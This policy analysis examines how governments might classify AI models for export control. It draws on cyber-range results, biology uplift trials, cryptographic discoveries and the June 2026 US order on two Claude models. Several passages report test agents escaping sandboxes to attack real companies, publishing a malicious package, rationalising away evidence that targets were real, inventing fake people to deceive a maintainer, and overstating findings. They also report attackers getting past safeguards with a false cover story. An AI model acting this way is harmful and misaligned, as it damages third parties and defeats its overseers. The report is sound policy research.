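Models' general ability to act and their ability to attack have risen together. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it used METR's data to derive a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attacking skill increasingly comes from better autonomy and programming rather than special training. If so, a test of general ability to act would identify dangerous models roughly when they appear, and a function-specific entry would cover many of the same models, including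 some built for ordinary office work.

### Run-time compute

Scores on cyber tests also depend on how many tokens the evaluator lets an agent use. AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On the ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no special skill.

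AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. If a law required an export licence for models that could complete 10-hour tasks, the same weights would need a licence if tested with the larger budget but not if tested with the smaller one. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could.

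AISI calculated that one attempt at the range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could easily afford this, so a legal test should allow at least that many tokens. The result would still be a lower bound on the model's capability, because scores were still rising when AISI's attempts ended.

### Networks without defenders

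AISI's ranges exaggerate what an agent could do to a well-run company, because nobody defends the simulated networks and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI agents that strengthened the network, watched for intruders and responded to them. Attackers then succeeded in 0% to 55% of attempts, depending on the scenario. Irregular's short exercises also suggest that detection would hinder an agent. Astra solved every type of network-attack and exploitation task but scored 52% on tasks about avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

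AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The real incidents help test that conclusion.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

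Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people chose the targets and approved the main stages, and Claude did most of the work in between. The attackers relied mainly on freely available security tools rather than malicious software of their own. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results.

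Some security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders or confirm the story. The 80 to 90% figure is particularly hard to assess, since it depends on how one counts the steps of an attack and only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also sells the product whose power the report demonstrates. These are good reasons to distrust the percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that attackers used a commercial agent in this way, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing misuse of its own product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

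The agents in the campaign were weak by 2026 standards. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after detecting the campaign, could reliably complete cyber tasks of only about 16 minutes under a 2.5-million-token limit. People made the long-term plan and gave the agents many short jobs. A threshold set at several hours of autonomous work would not have covered those models.

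### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, while working on ExploitGym, had broken out of an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

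The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

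In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used login details from one of them, a security company's system, to extend the attack. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

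Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Since September, it has attributed them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the PyPI case with stronger hints that the target was not a simulation, Mythos 5 usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

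AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise AISI conducted in July, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and switched off the developers' filters, both common practice when evaluators want to measure a model's full ability.

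Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Evidence from real incidents is broadly consistent with AISI's cautious interpretation of its cyber-range results. Claude got into the three organisations in Anthropic's first report with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. The attack failed where an attentive person stood in the way, as in the AISI case. The Hugging Face break-in is the exception, because those models found a new flaw in software meant to contain them.

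The incidents also show that classifying AI by what it can do carries a risk that counting its training operations does not. To find out what an agent can do, an evaluator has to remove its safeguards and give it something to attack. A licensing office that tested every advanced agent would be running the most dangerous configuration of each one, and even a specialist government institute did not fully contain such agents.

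### The same skill in the hands of defenders

Defenders need much of the same capability as attackers because they have to find flaws before they can fix them. *ExploitGym* points out that knowing which flaws an attacker could really exploit also helps defenders decide what to repair first and check that a repair works. *CyberGym*'s tests of agents uncovered 34 zero-days and 18 old repairs that were incomplete. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find, reproduce and repair flaws, using 920 real ones. A high score could therefore indicate skill in either defence or attack. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search its own research platform for flaws, and found a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

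The largest public example came in October 2026. PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

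For a few days, the information that let website owners protect themselves was equally useful to criminals. A licence requirement on the models would not have prevented the leak, and it might have prevented the audits if the researchers had worked in a country that could not get a licence. The earlier dispute over intrusion software raised the same problem, and governments solved it by exempting people who report and repair flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for AI, in which researchers build strong attacking agents but confine them to audited ranges. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents make that proposal look harder to carry out than it did when the paper appeared in February.

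### Model, scaffold or access

A control list has to name an item, and in these cases the harm came from general commercial models combined with ordinary tools. The scaffold is the weakest candidate for control. The espionage group used a product for programmers, OpenAI's experts used the standard version of Codex, and AISI describes its own scaffold for narrow tasks as simple. A control on such software would cover ordinary coding tools and barely hinder attackers, who could easily write a basic version themselves. However, the existing intrusion-software entries may already cover a framework built specially to direct intrusions.

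The model accounts for much more of the danger. With the same token limit on the same cyber range, average progress varied from 11 to 28.5 steps depending on the model. Yet requiring a licence to export the weights would not have affected the espionage campaign, because the attackers used the model through accounts and never had its weights. The US export-control entry 4E091 has this gap because it covers copies of a model but not remote use.

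For closed models, a government would mainly want to control access, particularly access without safeguards. The evaluators in the AISI and Anthropic incidents had all switched off the developers' filters. Anthropic found that the filters it now sells with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already offers Astra at two levels of access. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses much security work, and approved defenders get more of its ability through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A government could require a licence only for foreign customers of Daybreak Blue, which would spare most harmless trade. But this approach relies on the filters and on the developer knowing its customers, and GTG-1002 got past both by telling a plausible story.

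Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, and anyone can then remove its safeguards. AISI and CAISI were able to use Kimi K3 to attack even with its safeguards in place. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* overstates the case in arguing that freely available models are now so useful to attackers that restricting one closed model achieves little. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven, and it completed no exploits on ExploitBench. But it completed The Last Ones only about three months after Mythos Preview first did, and a month after the US export order on two Claude models. Restricting the best closed models gives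 defenders some months to find and repair flaws, which helps if they use that time. A government would have to control an open-weight model before publication, because the exemption for public information usually applies afterwards.

Whichever item a government lists, it must also specify which ability makes the item dangerous, and the incidents suggest different answers. An entry for finding new vulnerabilities would cover Astra and the models that broke into Hugging Face, but not what Claude did in Anthropic's tests, where the models used well-known methods and kept going for between 10 and 34 hours a run. A general action test would capture that persistence. Neither criterion would have covered the models behind the espionage campaign unless lawmakers had set the threshold very low, at tasks of perhaps 15 minutes, and that threshold would now cover almost every coding assistant on sale.

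## Where answers alone are the danger: biology and cryptography

An intruder's AI agent does damage by taking actions, but a model can also be dangerous because of the information it gives people. A microbiologist whose experiment keeps failing may only need to know what is going wrong, and a code-breaker may only need a few pages of mathematics. If governments classify AI by how well it takes actions, they could miss models that provide this kind of help.

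### Troubleshooting tests for virologists

When a laboratory experiment goes wrong, working out why often takes experience that nobody has written down. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures this skill. Each question describes a practical problem and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which 172 of the 279 questions also require interpreting an image.

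An answer counts only if it identifies every true statement in a list, so someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in Götting and colleagues' study, even in their own specialisms.

This result is awkward for an action test. METR put o3's 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half, so a law that listed only agents with horizons above four hours would not have covered o3.

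### Whether the answers help a beginner

A model that answers virology questions better than a virologist may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who had several AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Participants did all the tasks at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

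| Task set | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| One coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | – |

The paper describes the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. AI showed no benefit on the long design task, perhaps because the researchers had given both groups the published paper that explained the method. If so, AI helps partly by finding the right source.

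The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for beginners using AI and 33% for experts. The written tests had a small group of ten people, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

The best evidence on physical work is less alarming. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and let them retry as often as they liked. One group could use the internet, while the other could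 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly overall or on any single task, although 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching a procedure may teach manual skills better than reading about it.

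This null result is weaker than it looks, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, and today's models are much stronger.

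The computer-based study suggests that AI's answers can give a beginner an expert's score on paper, but the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of hands-on skill still stops most beginners. Trained biologists already have that skill and can also tell a bad answer from a good one. This matters for classification because advice alone would probably matter most for trained biologists, and neither study tested them with AI.

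Companies already consider the advice a model can give when they decide how strictly to protect it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials in which beginners planned how to acquire biological weapons, and the help they got from Claude Opus 4 was one reason the company gave the model a stricter safety level. Such trials could support a control-list entry for biological advice, but they are slow and often small. Some earlier ones had only 8 to 10 participants.

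### Small models that design proteins and genomes

Some biological models don't hold conversations or take actions. ProteinMPNN, a tool from the University of Washington, takes the shape of a protein and proposes sequences that should fold into it. It has fewer than 2 million parameters. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, predicts and generates DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, that training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a fifth of the EU's threshold but above the lower threshold that the 2023 US order set for biological models. Both models would score close to zero on an action test, like the program that finds destroyers in photographs.

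These tools can do things that worry biosecurity specialists. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used open protein-design tools to generate altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on a computer. The software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of the altered versions. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. In another 2025 study, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design whole genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses.

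Both projects depended on specialists, and King's also needed a laboratory, so the tools extend what a skilled group can do but don't make an unskilled group skilled. Still, both tests clearly fail to cover these tools.

A function-specific entry fits them better. Unlike a general chatbot, a protein-design model has a narrow purpose that an official can identify from its documentation, although vaccine makers use such models for the same purpose. An entry could also refer to training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and a licensing officer could check a dataset for such omissions. But both models' weights are already public, and anyone with Evo 2's weights can train it further on the missing data.

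### Mathematical findings in late 2026

In cryptography, the danger may be a discovery rather than a model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of the standard cipher AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Neither attack affects systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them as ordinary research. The model did the HAWK work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

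Later findings were more sensitive. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

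VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two people who said all three had. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. Google's research almost stopped in November.

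Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December after their researchers separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause. The new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

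The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters story. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency might see significant findings first, and companies might have to limit what customers can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that telling AI laboratories to stop cryptographic research is unwise and bound to fail. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is strong against a permanent ban, because the weaknesses already exist and anybody with a good enough model may find them. It is weaker against a short pause, which gives banks and governments time to replace vulnerable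 systems if rivals are months behind. But a pause that also stops defenders from learning which systems are weak could waste some of that time.

An action test would probably have flagged the models involved, since 60 hours of research is a long task by any current measure. But it would have flagged them for their general ability as agents, not for code-breaking. An export licence requirement for the models would not have covered the discovery, which an American company made in its own laboratory with an unreleased model. US officials acted on the findings and on the research itself.

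### When an answer is an export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US export rules already cover some dangerous AI answers, because they define controlled technology by its content. Information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. The same reasoning applies to the separate US rules on arms.

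The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen in practice. It worked with an expert in the arms rules to ask models from four leading US developers for technical information about several categories of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category, in response to plain questions that made no attempt to trick it. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test did not establish that they were accurate.

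Suppose an engineer in China asks an American chatbot for the design of a controlled radar component and gets it. US dual-use rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending. Just Security argues that for a closed model, this is most plausibly the company that built and runs it, because the company decides who gets access and which answers to block. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company could still be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

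Public information is exempt, so a company might argue that its model only repeats what is already public. Just Security gives several reasons this defence can fail. A model may combine scattered facts into something no source contains, and some of its sources may not meet the legal definition of published. Giving an answer to one customer is also different from publishing it to everybody.

The argument fits the text of the rules, but no agency had endorsed it in authoritative guidance when Just Security published it. A reasonable objection is that a firm that sells engineering software does not export every missile part a foreign customer designs with it. A chatbot differs because it supplies technical knowledge the customer lacked, but the difference shrinks when the customer provides most of the design and asks only for a correction.

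Even if the argument is right, a company could hardly apply for a licence before each answer. Deciding whether information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. Blocking every doubtful topic would make the product far less useful to ordinary engineers. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, taking account of what foreign models can already provide.

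Under the rule on deemed exports, an American company may also need a licence if a foreign employee gets controlled technology from an internal model. The rule might cover a cryptographic weakness if officials treated it as technology for a listed code-breaking tool. Just Security points out that universities and defence firms already manage similar risks by logging access, screening staff and training them. An AI company could do the same for its employees much more easily than for millions of anonymous customers.

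### Agents that run experiments

Defenders of an action test can reply that the line between answering and acting is disappearing. If an agent can design an experiment, send it to a robot, read the results and try again, no person has to do the lab work, so the lack of skill that limited the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial no longer matters. The researchers caution that their results may not hold for models connected to laboratory automation, which they did not test.

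Some evidence supports this reply. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and carry out well-known chemical reactions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The model proposed each new round of experiments based on the results of the last, while staff prepared the materials and loaded the machines.

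These were harmless procedures in well-equipped laboratories, and success at them is weak evidence that an agent could complete a dangerous project. Few people have access to such a laboratory, and its owner can check who the customers are and what they order. For now, that check may be a more practical control than a threshold on the agent, because the agent can do far less biological harm without the robots. Cryptography has no such check, because an agent looking for a mathematical weakness needs only computing power, which the company running it already has.

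## The US export order on two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration used a private letter to put an export control on two commercial AI models, some months before it responded to the code-breaking discoveries with private requests to a few companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials acted on what they believed the models could do, but they named two products and published no threshold.

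### Eighteen days in June

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all its customers and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group of partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both products run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its help with tasks such as finding software flaws, and Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards.

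Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Fable 5 had been available for three days, according to TechSpot. Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

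The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the order. Approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

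Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers on 1 July.

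### The disputed trigger

According to the administration, Amazon had warned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Baran adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared the concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would not tell a House committee whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

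Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its faults. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. It also thought that if recalling a product over a narrow bypass became the general standard, every developer would have to stop releasing new models.

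The two accounts are partly compatible, because a bypass can be real and still produce nothing useful to an attacker. Outsiders cannot judge whether the demonstration Anthropic reviewed was all the evidence the government had. Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that nearly all the public evidence is second-hand and much of it comes from parties with an interest in the outcome. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. If true, the report would mean the order was about who had the model, whereas the other accounts imply it was about what the model could do once its safeguards failed.

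### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something that would not otherwise require one. It cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows the Bureau to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

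The power in section 744.22 is a catch-all control, so it depends on the recipient, but Lutnick applied it to everybody. Under the order, a paralegal in Toronto needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this breadth odd, since the regulation names a defined set of countries and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

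### Whether a model, or access to one, can be an export

Treating the model itself as the controlled item was new. Earlier controls dealt with software and source code, and the unenforced entry 4E091 covers a model's weights. Export law defines "technology" by its use for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify such an item for Fable 5. Commerce might have cited intrusion software, since the control list already covers the technology for developing it, but would then have had to argue that a general model was "required" to develop it.

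Treating remote access as an export was a bigger departure. When the paralegal in Toronto sends Fable 5 a contract to check, the text goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. The Bureau had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet in this way is not an export of the software, and companies had relied on those opinions since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

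The deemed export rule raises a similar difficulty for foreign users inside the United States because it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. Anthropic's engineers are in a different position because some of them work with the weights directly.

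Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can get part of the technology through access alone, by training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

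The analogy fits the regulations, but it understates how well distillation works, as DeepSeek's small models showed. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it would more readily justify limiting bulk use by unknown customers than banning a single question from a paralegal.

The government had two other legal options, and neither was clearly better. It could have argued that particular answers are controlled technology, a theory that Just Security has set out in detail. But the letter named the models, not their outputs, and restricted access before any answer existed. The government could also have used sanctions law, which the Treasury has already applied to some cloud services for Russia. However, sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

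### A lawsuit and a review that did not happen

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government exceeded its powers under the export-control statute.

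Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a decision on whether using a model remotely counts as an export, so the government can make the same argument next time. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* had already noted that the letter of 26 June did little to settle such questions.

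Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask how Commerce had reached its decision. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their twelve questions, which include what criteria and evidence Commerce had used, whether the worrying capability was unique to these models, and whether officials had tested every developer's models against the same standard. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

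Kessler's testimony answered part of this. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place and that Kessler said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. This explains why the Bureau could act so fast under section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817, the other power Lutnick had cited and the one the four members had asked about.

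### Names instead of a threshold

The letter listed the controlled items as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", so a licensing officer could apply the order without measuring anything. The reported reason for the order was a specific cyber ability, finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. That is closer to a function-specific entry than to an action test, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials cared how long the models could work unaided or how well they used tools in general.

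The one real advantage of naming products is speed. Lutnick acted three days after the release, far less time than METR needs to measure a time horizon or OpenAI needed to classify GPT-6 Astra. A government that suspects a model is dangerous may not want to leave it publicly available while waiting for such an evaluation.

Other developers could not tell from the letter whether their models would be next. A model's name is also a poor guide to what it can do, because a developer can improve a model without renaming it, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos Preview, or rename a model without changing it.

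The way the order ended is hard to explain by the models' capabilities. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and could therefore do more for an attacker, returned on 26 June, before the safer Fable 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who received the models, since they could vet a short list of infrastructure companies but not hundreds of millions of customers. The conditions of the order's final withdrawal concerned Anthropic's conduct rather than the models' capabilities. Axios could not establish how the company had dealt with the original jailbreak concern.

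### New capability or any sensitive capability

Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that the episode did not settle which of two theories of control should apply. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it would let an adversary do materially more than the alternatives already allow. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models on the market have the same ability.

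Suppose a new American model can find a certain kind of flaw in software.

| Who else offers a model that can find it | Incremental-risk approach | Capability-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Control | Control |
| Other American companies, with closed models | Depends on the comparison | Control |
| Anyone, through an open-weight model | No control | Control |

The argument for incremental risk is that restricting an ability the whole world already has harms American companies and their allies considerably but denies an adversary very little. More than a hundred cybersecurity researchers made a similar practical objection to the June order, which had taken a useful tool away from defenders. Judging models by incremental risk also keeps controls rare, even though almost every frontier model can do something an official might call sensitive.

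Hoefer's main argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so by the time a government has proof that a model is new, the proof may be useless. The approach is also easier to run because an official has to know only what one model can do, whereas an incremental judgement requires current knowledge of every serious rival, including foreign ones. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards this broader approach because it is easier, whether or not it is the better policy.

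The argument from irreversibility is strong for published weights but much weaker for remote access. Anthropic shut off both models within hours of receiving the letter. An attacker would still have had any flaws already found, and a rival laboratory any answers already collected, but neither would still have had access to the models. A government can therefore wait a little for evidence before restricting a closed model, but it has to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model before the weights are published.

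Anthropic's defence belongs in the middle row of the table because it compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, another closed American model that the government could also have restricted. If the two models had the same ability, controlling only Fable 5 achieved little, but that is as much a reason to control both as to control neither. An incremental test needs a stated baseline. For export control, the sensible baseline is what a foreign buyer could still get if the United States restricted everything it could. The 2025 diffusion rule came close to this by exempting closed models no better than the best open ones.

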